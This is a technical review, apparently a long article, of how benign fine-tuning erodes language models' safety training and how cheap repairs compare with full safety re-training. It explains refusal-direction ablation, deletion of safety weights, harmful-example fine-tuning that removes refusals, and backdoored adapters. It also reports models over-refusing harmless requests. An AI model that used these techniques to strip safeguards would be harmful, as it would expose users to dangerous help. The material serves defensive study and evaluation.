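# Repairing the safety of fine-tuned language models: cheap methods compared with full safety re-training

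## How fine-tuning weakens safety training

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a smaller dataset, to fit it to a particular task or style. A bank, for example, might fine-tune a general chat model on its customer correspondence. Such a model has usually had safety training, which teaches it to refuse requests for help with things like fraud or weapons, or to answer them safely. Fine-tuning often weakens that behaviour, even when the new data contain nothing harmful. The owner can then repeat the safety training with all the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) free to change, which is called full safety re-training. A cheaper option is to apply a correction to the fine-tuned model, called a safety repair. Whether a repair can replace full re-training depends a good deal on whether fine-tuning erases the earlier safety training or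 only stops it from taking effect.

### Base, instruct and fine-tuned models

A language model starts as a base model, trained only to predict text. Given a question, it may answer or it may continue with more questions. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, points out that a base model also reproduces the patterns of its training data indiscriminately, including misinformation and toxicity. Later training turns it into an instruct model, which follows instructions and refuses harmful ones. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers to sample requests, and then train it on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank competing answers, a separate reward model learns to predict the rankings, and training adjusts the language model's weights so that its answers score higher. Direct preference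 optimisation trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. Training the instruct model again, on the bank's correspondence, produces a fine-tuned model.

Safety training works through the same mechanism. Traditionally, it teaches the model to comply or refuse depending on what the user seems to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how brittle this can be. OpenAI's o3 fully answered a technically worded question about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but refused when the same question was put more bluntly. For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to rewarding safe answers. Each answer gets a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is *h* × *s*, so a plainly unsafe answer earns nothing however helpful it is. Research on how fine-tuning damages safety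 has mostly measured refusal, the older training target.

### Who faces the problem

Fine-tuned models are common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the leading public site for sharing them, and found large family trees of fine-tuned models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of downloads there to models made by supervised fine-tuning, more than to any other kind of derived model.

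A company that adapts an open model is in the best position to fix it. It holds the weights, knows its own data, and can usually still get the original instruct model for comparison. Repair is harder for a provider that sells fine-tuning, because customers supply the data and the provider trains and hosts the result. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety at One Shot* that the provider bears responsibility for outputs shaped by data it did not choose. The provider may also have many such models, so the cost of each repair matters.

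Some users download someone else's adapter, a small add-on file that changes a model's behaviour. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) reports a census of 7,051 public adapters for seven base models, in which 1% of the adapters received 30% of the downloads. A popular adapter that weakens a model's refusals can therefore reach many people, few of whom will have seen its training data. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), warns that attackers can also publish adapters with hidden triggers.

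### The 2023 finding, and what has held up

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) made the effect widely known in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, through its public interface, and Meta's open Llama-2-7b-Chat, then tested both on 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. GPT-4, the judge model, scored the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate below is the share of answers that scored 5.

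| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (general instructions, harmless) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (general instructions, harmless) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model. The bottom rows matter more to an honest owner than the more dramatic top rows, because a filter for harmful training examples would find nothing to remove in Alpaca. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may forget its safety training, or that learning to be more helpful may conflict with being harmless, but they did not decide between the two explanations.

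Both models are now old. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent confirmation in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on harmless data, producing 138 fine-tuned models. In 84 of the 138, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least ten percentage points. Most later work calls this share the attack success rate (ASR).

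General instruction data caused most of the damage, and one such dataset, Alpaca, weakened refusal in every model trained on it. School mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusal unchanged, but the mathematics problems raised the rate of harmful answers in one model, OLMo-2-13B, by 23 to 35 points. Even repeating the same training with a different random seed shifted the result by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. A model's owner therefore cannot infer the damage from the dataset or from an earlier run.

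*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a steeper loss of safety. After training on only 100 Alpaca examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's ASR rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. The paper calls the accompanying loss of general ability mild, which understates it. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, and to 28.0% after 5,000 examples, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Because the training also did this much damage to general ability, the safety figures are probably towards the worse end of what a careful company would see.

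### LoRA and rank

Full-parameter training updates every weight. Much fine-tuning instead uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which uses fewer computing resources and which Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in *LoRA* (2021). People use LoRA both to make the fine-tuned models that stop refusing harmful requests and to repair them.

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA leaves such a matrix *W* frozen and trains a correction beside it:

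W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* is *d* × *r* and *A* is *r* × *k*, so *BA* has the same shape as *W*. The constant α sets the strength of the correction, and *r* is the correction's rank. Every column of *BA* is a linear combination of the *r* columns of *B*, so the correction can change the layer's output in at most *r* independent directions, whatever the input. Hu and colleagues start *B* at zero, so training begins from the original model.

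A 4096 × 4096 matrix, a common size in models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 8, *B* and *A* have 4096 × 8 = 32,768 entries each, so LoRA trains 65,536 parameters, or 0.39% of the number in the full matrix. At rank 16, the median in Kliukovkin's census, the share is 0.78%. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, LoRA reduced the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The owner can keep that file separate and swap it for another, or permanently add *BA* to *W*, after which the model runs as fast as it did before fine-tuning.

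LoRA's low rank limits the directions in which fine-tuning can change the weights, but not the size of the change. A rank-8 adapter can still change a model a lot, and training one on harmless data can still undo refusal. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Alpaca. After 100 examples, the attack success rate was 2.4% with LoRA and 75.4% with full-parameter training. After 5,000 examples, the rate with LoRA had reached 44.8%.

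### How few directions carry refusal

If a rank-8 change can switch refusal off, perhaps refusal itself depends on very little. The strongest evidence lies in a model's activations, the vectors of numbers that pass from layer to layer as it processes text. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded the activations of 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, on harmful and on harmless requests. They then subtracted one average from the other:

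refusal direction = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

The calculation gives one candidate direction for each layer and token position after the request, and the researchers kept the one that best controlled refusal. Suppressing activations along that direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction to the activations made them refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga is potentially harmful.

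Describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals and found a distinct direction for each, with safety refusals closer to one another than to refusals such as "I am not able to do that". Yet steering a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing (refusing harmless requests that look harmful). One direction therefore works well for controlling refusal, but it leaves out much of what the model is refusing and why.

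In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched two Llama-2 chat models for the parts that mattered for safe answers but not for general ability. These made up about 3% of the parameters or, when measured as directions in the weight matrices, 2.5% of the ranks. Deleting them raised the attack success rate (ASR) from zero to over 90% and left general ability mostly intact. However, freezing them during later fine-tuning protected the model only against small changes. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may create new routes around the frozen safety weights. If so, restoring the original safety weights would not be enough, and a repair would also have to act on whatever fine-tuning had added.

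Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, dispute the idea that safety has a separate place in a model's weights. In five Llama and Qwen models, they identified the main directions in which safety training had moved the weights and found that later fine-tuning, whether useful or harmful, had unusually strong effects along them. When they fine-tuned on mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples and then removed the part of the update that lay along these directions, harmfulness and mathematical skill fell together.

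This does not contradict the evidence that a few directions can control refusal, because those directions may also encode other things. The objection matters for repair because a small correction might restore refusal but also reduce task performance somewhat.

### Suppressed or erased

A fine-tuned model that answers harmful requests may have lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, or it may have stopped acting on it. A refusal rate alone cannot show which, so Cao and colleagues fitted linear probes, simple classifiers that read harmfulness from the activations, on each original model and applied the same probes, unchanged, to every fine-tuned version. At the last token of the request (a token is a word or a piece of one), the probes distinguished harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 models, including one that answered 91.7% of the harmful requests.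 But slightly later, at the final token before the answer begins, the gap between harmful and harmless requests along the refusal direction had shrunk to a median of 43% of its original size in the models with weakened refusal, compared with 88% in the others.

So the distinction survives, at least in a form that a probe can detect. A probe can't show whether the model uses the information it detects, and Cao and colleagues make no causal claim. Their probes also separated requests less clearly when the requests came from sources absent from their training data. On those requests, the separation at the request in the models with weakened refusal was 84% of its original size.

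Guo and colleagues intervened directly by copying the final-layer activation at the start of the answer from a safe model into its fine-tuned version, which recovered 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This is weak evidence because the model computes its next word directly from that activation, so the transplant was almost certain to succeed. In a second test, they changed no weights but started the answer with a fixed apology. The ASR dropped from 59.6% to 2.1% for one fine-tuned Llama model and from 85.7% to 34.9% for another. This result is also weaker support than it first appears, since even a model with no safety training would tend to continue an apology as a refusal. Stronger evidence is that as few as ten safety examples, or fifty after heavier fine-tuning, restored refusal.

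These findings suggest the low-rank hypothesis. If fine-tuning has suppressed refusal rather than erased it, and if the link from recognising harm to refusing runs through few directions, then adding some low-rank correction *C* to the fine-tuned weights *W* should make the model refuse again while doing its task about as well as before. Zhang and colleagues support this with evidence that training on safety examples pushes the weights mostly in a few directions, nearly opposite to those for harmful examples. Full safety re-training changes the weights in many more directions than refusal requires. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) found that the change it made to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model had an effective rank of roughly 40 to 100 in most layers, whereas an adapter of rank 1 was enough to make the model refuse. The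 hypothesis would fail if fine-tuning had destroyed the recognition of harm, since the model would then have to learn it again. It would also fail if Ponkshe and colleagues are right that the correction cannot avoid the directions the task needs, since restoring refusal would then interfere with the task.

Developers can also try to prevent the damage before or during fine-tuning, rather than repair the finished model. Li and colleagues sort defences by whether they act before, during or after fine-tuning, and the methods that Zhang and colleagues compare include one of each: Vaccine makes the model more resistant in advance by disturbing its internal representations during safety training, Lisa mixes safety data into the fine-tuning itself, and Antidote prunes harmful weights afterwards. Prevention can help without fully preserving safety. When Qi and colleagues mixed 250 to 1,000 safety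 examples into the Alpaca data for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the harmfulness rate was about 20 to 22%, compared with 31.8% without those examples and 5.5% before fine-tuning. Prevention also requires control over the training, which the company and the provider have if they think of it in time, but someone who downloads a finished adapter can only repair it.

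## Measuring safety before and after a repair

The owner has to test the fine-tuned model itself, because neither the training data nor an earlier run reliably shows how much safety it has lost. The tests should cover the original instruct model and the fine-tuned model before and after repair. Comparing the repaired model with the unrepaired one shows the effect of the repair, and comparing it with the instruct model shows how much damage remains or how much caution the repair has added.

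The two comparisons can lead to different conclusions. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only slightly, from 91.5% to 87.5%, but on adversarial prompts about lending, the share of replies that cited a protected attribute such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. After repair, general refusal rose to 97.5%, above the original level, while biased lending replies fell only to 83.3%. All the lending percentages are multiples of 1/24, which suggests a test of just 24 prompts, so the exact size of the remaining gap is uncertain. Still, a general test would have missed most of the problem, so an owner should also test with harmful requests from the model's own field.

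### Five measurements

| Measurement | A current test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | SORRY-Bench: 440 requests in 44 categories | Attack success rate (ASR) |
| Over-refusal | OR-Bench Hard-1k: harmless requests that sound alarming | Share refused |
| Task performance | Examples of the owner's task, kept out of training | Accuracy, or whatever the task requires |
| General ability | MMLU for knowledge, IFEval for following instructions | Accuracy |
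| Coherence | Perplexity of the replies to the harmful requests | Lower usually means more fluent |

A model's refusal rate on one set of harmful requests is a poor guide to its rate on others. Seth and colleagues tested a Llama model with 8 billion parameters after fine-tuning it on medical data. It refused 79.5% of the requests in HarmBench and 22.1% of those in AdvBench, two widely used collections. Published results are also hard to compare, because methods are often tested on different datasets. In *SafeTuneBed*, Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025) looked at 24 methods for preserving safety and found that over 60% had been tested on a combination of datasets that no other method used.

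The other four measurements show whether a repair lowered the ASR by damaging the model. Over-refusal needs its own test because a model that refused everything would have an ASR of zero but be useless. Repairs can also ruin task performance. SCRUB, one of the repairs that Seth and colleagues ran, reduced a model's score on school mathematics problems to zero.

Coherence is the least familiar item on the list. To measure it, the tester passes each reply to a separate language model and calculates

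perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

where *n* is the number of tokens in the reply and *pᵢ* is the probability that the separate model gave to token *i*, given the text before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the separate model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Researchers also report a fine-tuned model's own perplexity on a fixed text such as Wikipedia articles. That figure measures how well the model predicts text, and a model can do this well while giving garbled replies.

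### One-word answers scored as unsafe

The best case for measuring coherence comes from *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, June 2026), a study from the National Research Council Canada. The researchers fine-tuned four instruct models, two Llama and two Qwen, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each on five harmless datasets: Alpaca's general instructions, school mathematics, science questions with worked reasoning, multiple-choice science questions (ARC), and true-or-false questions about a passage (BoolQ). For each pairing of model and dataset, they tried four LoRA settings, with rank 16 or 64 and adapters on some or all of the linear layers. They saved the model after each of five passes through the data, which produced 400 fine-tuned versions.

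The researchers sent these models 1,840 harmful requests from four collections and used two judge models to assess the replies. Meta's Llama Guard 3 labelled each reply as harmful or safe, and the judge supplied with SORRY-Bench labelled whether the reply fulfilled the request.

Training on ARC teaches a model to answer with a single letter, and training on BoolQ teaches it to answer "True" or "False". Some of the models kept answering this way whatever the question. One Llama model, asked for a guide to destroying the evidence of a murder, replied "FALSE", and Llama Guard labelled the reply unsafe. Llama Guard also labelled many other meaningless replies unsafe, probably because its training data contained nothing like them. The measured harmfulness rate was 27.0% for the original 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 48.7% for its most accurate ARC-trained version. Training the original model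 on mathematics instead lowered the rate to 8.5%.

An owner who saw only the 48.7% would try to repair the safety of a model that had mainly lost the ability to hold a conversation. A repair could then appear to succeed just by bringing back full sentences. Safe LoRA, the one repair in the study, did restore some coherence on these two datasets, so part of its measured safety gain there may come from that. Counting refusal phrases doesn't solve the problem, because the ASR in Hossain and colleagues' toolkit counts any reply without such a phrase as a successful attack, even a bare "C".

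Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity alongside every safety score. They also suggest rewriting the harmful requests in the format of the task if the model will only give short answers. Reading a few dozen replies is easier than either and would reveal this failure immediately.

Even when replies were coherent, the conclusion could depend on the test. After training on mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's harmfulness rate was well below its original level on SORRY-Bench but above it on another set of requests, chosen for plainly harmful intent. The choice of judge also mattered. For the smallest Llama model, harmfulness fell between the first and last passes through the data while compliance rose. Both labels can be correct, because a model can answer a harmful request without helping anyone do harm. Measuring compliance suits a model trained to refuse harmful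 requests, while measuring harmfulness suits one trained to answer them safely. Using the same requests and the same judge before and after the repair matters most.

### An audit of public models

The Canadian researchers fine-tuned models themselves, but Han and Takahashi (2026) tested fine-tuned models that other people had published. Their November paper, *Safety Direction Adapter*, also proposes a patch for such models. They took the four base models of 1 to 2 billion parameters with the most fine-tuned descendants on Hugging Face, which gave 2,688 candidates. A keyword search of the descriptions cut the number to 1,298. A language model then checked how well each description documented the task, method, data and safety measures, and Han and Takahashi picked a varied final set by hand. They kept two families, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, and later added two groups of larger models.

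The audit uses 15 benchmarks, grouped into four axes, with 12,538 prompts in all. Five benchmarks cover harmful requests, five cover help with cyberattacks, three cover over-refusal and two cover general ability. Each axis is scored from 0 to 100 and higher is better, so a drop in the over-refusal score means the model refused more harmless requests. The table shows the average change from the instruct model, in points.

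| Group | Harmful requests | Cyberattacks | Over-refusal | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (8 models) | −4.9 | −4.8 | +2.6 | −9.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (4 models) | +0.7 | −2.3 | −20.1 | −9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (4 models) | +1.4 | −8.4 | −3.8 | −13.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (4 models) | −2.3 | +0.1 | −3.5 | −8.5 |

General ability fell in every group, and by more than safety did. The small Qwen models got worse mainly by over-refusing. The original model accepted 46.4% of the harmless requests, while the fine-tuned models accepted 26.3% on average. A repair that made these models refuse more often would worsen this problem.

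Some models became safer. Vikhr-Instruct, a Llama model trained on instructions with written-out reasoning, gained 6.2 points on harmful requests with almost no change in over-refusal, though its general ability fell by 5.4 points. A Qwen model trained to call software tools gained 18.5 points on harmful requests but lost 29.7 on over-refusal. Much of its apparent safety came from refusing more of everything, so ranking the models by safety score alone would have overrated it.

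These averages come from a hand-picked set of models, including some whose makers deliberately removed refusal, so they don't represent Hugging Face as a whole. The Llama average also counts the base model as a fine-tuned model. Without the base model, the average Llama losses are 3.1 points on safety and 9.0 on general ability. The general ability score is weak evidence for the smallest models, because the Llama instruct model scored only 16.9. Guessing would earn 25 on MMLU, one of the two benchmarks behind that score, so many of the losses may reflect badly formatted answers.

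### How far to trust a judge model

The audit's safety figures also depend on three judge models, which labelled each reply by majority vote. Han and Takahashi examined about 276,000 replies from patched models and found that all three judges agreed on 22.4% of them, less than the 25% expected if each judge had chosen between the two labels at random.

The majority vote is more reliable than this suggests on some tests. A fourth model, used as a check, agreed with the majority on 95.4% of a sample from MMLU and 79.2% of one from HarmBench, but on only 52.5% of a sample about cyberattacks. Relying on one judge could reverse a conclusion. By majority vote, the patch improved the safety of the small Llama models by 8.5 points. When each judge's labels were used alone on the same replies, from slightly fewer models, one judge's labels showed an improvement of 12.1 points and those of each of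 the other two showed a loss of 0.1. Han and Takahashi did not check the labels against human ones, and they treat the size of any change as approximate.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests four judge models, including Llama Guard 3, against 6,642 human labels and finds that on average they did only slightly better than chance. The test was unusually hard, though. Many of the replies came from attacks, which use prompts built to get past a model's refusals, and people labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so plain refusals, which are easy to judge, were mostly missing. An owner who tests a model with ordinary harmful requests should expect fewer errors than this, but an unchecked judge is not reliable enough for testing against attacks.

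Stronger judges have done better on ordinary tests. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges of 15,822 replies to a Bengali test. They found overall attack success rates of 53.6% and 50.0%, respectively, and ranked the tested models almost identically. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), the judge and a human annotator agreed on unsafe replies with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86.

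Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa corrects agreement for chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The correction is large when unsafe replies are rare, as they should be after a good repair. Two judges in the same paper agreed on 95.2% of 250 replies, with one flagging 21 as unsafe and the other 19. Judges who flagged that many at random would agree on 85.3%, so kappa is only 0.67. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also recommends chance-corrected figures over raw agreement.

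Agreement also hides the direction of the errors. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on models that take spoken input, compared a judge with people on 500 replies. The judge flagged 43 of the 314 replies that people considered safe and missed 3 of the 186 that they considered unsafe. That is a false-alarm rate of 13.7% and a miss rate of 1.6%. The measured ASR is then

measured ASR = true ASR × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − true ASR) × false-alarm rate

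Suppose a repair lowers the true ASR from 40% to 5%. With these error rates, the ASR measured by the judge would fall from 47.6% to 17.9%, so the repair would look much less complete than it was.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes multiplying the measured ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that really are harmful. In this example precision is 83% before the repair and 27% after it, so a correction calculated on one model would be badly wrong for the other. The false-alarm rate may also change with the repair, because a blunt refusal is easier to judge than a hedged answer. The method also ignores harmful replies that the judge missed. Labelling a random sample of flagged and unflagged replies from each of the three models by hand is safer.

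### How many prompts are enough

Even if the judge makes no mistakes, an ASR measured on a small test is uncertain, because the prompts are only a sample of the harmful requests users might send, and another sample would give a somewhat different ASR. The usual 95% error bar for a rate *p̂* measured on *n* prompts is *p̂* ± 1.96√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that this bar has zero width when *p̂* is 0, which would imply that a model with no unsafe replies in 20 attempts is certain never to give one.

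They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian equivalent. The Wilson interval contains every true rate *p* that satisfies

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The right-hand side now depends on the true rate, so it isn't 0 when the measured rate is 0. Setting *p̂* = 0 and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of 3.84/(*n* + 3.84), where 3.84 is 1.96 squared. The table applies the formula to a set of 100 prompts, to the 330 that Qi and colleagues used in 2023, and to the 1,840 in the Canadian study.

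| Prompts | 95% interval, no unsafe replies | 95% interval, about 5% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 to 3.7% | 2.2 to 11.2% (5 replies) |
| 330 | 0 to 1.2% | 3.2 to 8.1% (17 replies) |
| 1,840 | 0 to 0.2% | 4.1 to 6.1% (92 replies) |

A model with a perfect score on 100 prompts could still answer one harmful request in 27. Over-refusal scores are also uncertain. A model that refuses 25 of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, a common test, has an over-refusal rate somewhere between 6.9% and 14.3%. Few papers on repair report such ranges, but *ShallowDefend* (2026), on safety training for long conversations, gives a Wilson interval for nearly every safety and over-refusal score.

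Using the same prompts before and after a repair makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a fine-tuned model gives 33 unsafe replies to 330 prompts and the repaired model gives 17, a fall of 4.8 percentage points. If the two tests used different prompts, the margin of error would be about 4.0 points either way. If they used the same prompts, and the repair made 18 unsafe replies safe and 2 safe replies unsafe, the margin would be about 2.6 points. With the same prompts, the owner can also find and read the two requests that the repaired model handled worse.

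These intervals assume that the prompts are independent. But SORRY-Bench has ten prompts in each category, and a model that answers one request for a threatening message will probably answer others. The intervals are therefore too narrow, and Bowyer and colleagues show that the standard correction for clustered prompts also fails on small tests.

The model's own randomness adds to the error. Most chat models choose each word partly by chance, and a setting called the temperature controls how much. At temperature 0, they always choose the most likely word. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) ran SORRY-Bench five times on the same models at temperature 0.7, and the scores generally varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the originals. Fine-tuned Llama models were also more harmful on average at 0.7 than at 0, but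 temperature made no clear difference for Mistral models. Tests at temperature 0 are easier to repeat but can miss unsafe replies that users will see, so the owner should also test each model several times at the temperature the product will use.

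## Full safety re-training: what it takes, costs and damages

Once tests confirm that fine-tuning has weakened a model's safety, the obvious remedy is to repeat the safety training. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the computing takes under an hour on one current graphics chip (GPU) and costs a few dollars. The safety examples and the testing cost far more, and the skills that the model loses matter far more too. A cheap repair therefore can't save much on the training run, so it is worth using only if it needs less data or does less damage.

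### Three procedures called re-training

People use the word "re-training" for three procedures that start from different models.

| Procedure | Starting model | Data | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training on the fine-tuned model | The fine-tuned model | Harmful requests with safe replies, usually with some general examples | Anyone who holds the weights |
| Repeating the fine-tuning with safety data mixed in | The original instruct model | The task data and safety examples | Anyone who holds the instruct model and the task data |
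| Repeating post-training, then fine-tuning again | The base model | The developer's instruction, preference and safety data, then the task data | The developer, or a well-funded group working with a fully open model |

The most direct form of full re-training is safety training on the fine-tuned model itself. The owner collects harmful requests, pairs them with safe replies, trains all the model's weights on these pairs for a few passes, and tests the result. Someone who has downloaded a finished model can do this without its original training data. Most research on full re-training is about this procedure.

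Repeating the fine-tuning means discarding the fine-tuned model and training the instruct model again, this time on task examples and safety examples together. This costs about as much as the original fine-tuning. A company can do it with its own data, and a provider can do it if it has kept the customer's data. It may leave much of the damage in place, as it did when Qi and colleagues added safety examples to the Alpaca data they used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo.

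Post-training is everything that turns a base model into an instruct model. Repeating it lets a developer change the model's safety policy from the start, but the owner still has to fine-tune the new instruct model, which can weaken its refusals again. Developers can also intervene earlier by adding synthetic alignment data to the text on which the base model trains. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that this complements post-training with only a marginal effect on general ability. Only someone who trains a model from scratch can use this method.

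### Three ways to train for safety

Supervised refusal training gives the model a harmful request *x* and a safe reply, and makes each token of that reply more likely. It minimises

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where *yₜ* is the token at position *t*. Every token counts equally, although the first few largely determine whether the model refuses.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs an unsafe reply to the same request as well. For any reply *y*, let *d(y)* = log p(y | x) − log p₀(y | x), where p₀ is the probability under the model before training. The method then minimises

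loss = −log σ(β[d(safe reply) − d(unsafe reply)])

Here σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training widens the gap between the two replies, and a larger β keeps the model closer to where it started.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need replies written in advance. The model writes several replies to each request, a judge model scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. The owner needs only requests and a trustworthy judge, but generating and scoring the replies takes extra computation.

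### Computing and memory for an 8-billion-parameter model

To process one token, a model multiplies by each of its weights once and adds up the results, which makes two operations per parameter. Training adds two more steps of the same size. One carries the error signal back through the layers, and the other calculates how each weight should change. That gives six operations per parameter:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

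Suppose the owner trains for three passes on 4,000 safety examples and 12,000 general ones, each 500 tokens long. That is 24 million tokens, which take 6 × 8 billion × 24 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations to train on.

An Nvidia H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at the usual precision. Training typically achieves about 40% of a chip's peak speed, the figure that *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) assumes, so the run would take 48 minutes of H100 time. It would take 2.6 hours on an older A100 and cost $3.90 at the $1.50 an hour that the same paper uses. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) gives a higher price of $14.21 an hour for the newer B200, but that chip is faster than an H100, so the run would still cost less than $15.

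Memory is a bigger obstacle. With AdamW, the standard optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights), each parameter typically needs 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for two running averages. Eight billion parameters therefore need 128 gigabytes, plus memory for the activations stored during training. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the owner must split the model across at least two.

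LoRA skips most of the work of calculating weight changes, because the original weights stay frozen. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* works out the saving for a matrix with *N* rows and *N* columns. Full-parameter training takes 3*N*² multiply-and-add steps per token, and LoRA at rank *r* takes 2*N*² + 6*Nr*, so

LoRA's share of the work = 2/3 + 2r/N

For a 4096 × 4096 matrix at rank 16, the share is 67.4%. LoRA would therefore save about 16 of the 48 minutes, or about a dollar.

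LoRA saves much more memory. The frozen weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take 16 gigabytes, and a rank-16 adapter on every layer, with its gradients and optimiser data, adds less than 1 gigabyte. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* reproduced the result on a 3-billion-parameter model, where LoRA learned as well as full-parameter training and used much less memory. But training must still load the frozen model and store its activations, as the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out.

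Measurements on a larger model agree with these estimates. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, trained all the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 safety examples for five passes. On eight H200 GPUs, this took 10 minutes with short replies and 15 minutes with long ones, or at most two GPU-hours. Training used 414 to 430 gigabytes of memory, about 13 bytes per parameter.

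### Data, testing and the search for a mixture

Creating good safety data takes more effort than the training run. One widely used set, SafeEdit, has 4,050 training examples. GPT-4 wrote the safe replies, a classifier trained on human labels looked for unsafe ones, and people corrected those by hand. The owner of a model used in an unusual field, such as lending, may have to write new examples. The owner also needs general examples to protect the model's other skills, and has to find a substitute if the developer's instruction data are not public.

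Testing can also take more compute than training. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026), a project on errors in code completion, reports its compute use in unusual detail. The project used about 1,100 H100-hours, roughly 640 for training and 500 for evaluation. Its 554 computing jobs included 427 completed evaluations but only 35 completed training runs. Testing one model on one benchmark took an average of 8 minutes on eight H100s, or just over one GPU-hour, which is more than the whole safety training run in the example above.

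An owner who tries five mixtures of data at three learning rates (the size of each training step) has 15 models to compare. At the rates above, training them would take about 12 GPU-hours, and testing them all on five benchmarks would take about 80. Most companies could afford this, and smaller tests would reduce the cost. The owner would still have to read samples of the replies and check the judge model, and this work grows with every extra version.

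Repeating post-training takes far more compute. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that post-training a fully open model with 32 billion parameters took about nine days on a cluster of 1,024 H100s. For the supervised stage, the developers tried four learning rates, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. Those runs used 36,864 GPU-hours, which would cost about $55,000 even at the A100 rate of $1.50 an hour. The final reinforcement learning runs took about five days, and the developers later continued the best one for another 21 days on 224 GPUs.

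Smaller projects cost less. According to *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the makers of DeepScaleR, a small mathematics model, reported that its reinforcement learning took 3,800 A100-hours and cost about $4,500. But most of this money goes toward general skills, so an owner who only wants to restore the model's refusals has little reason to repeat the training.

### The safety tax

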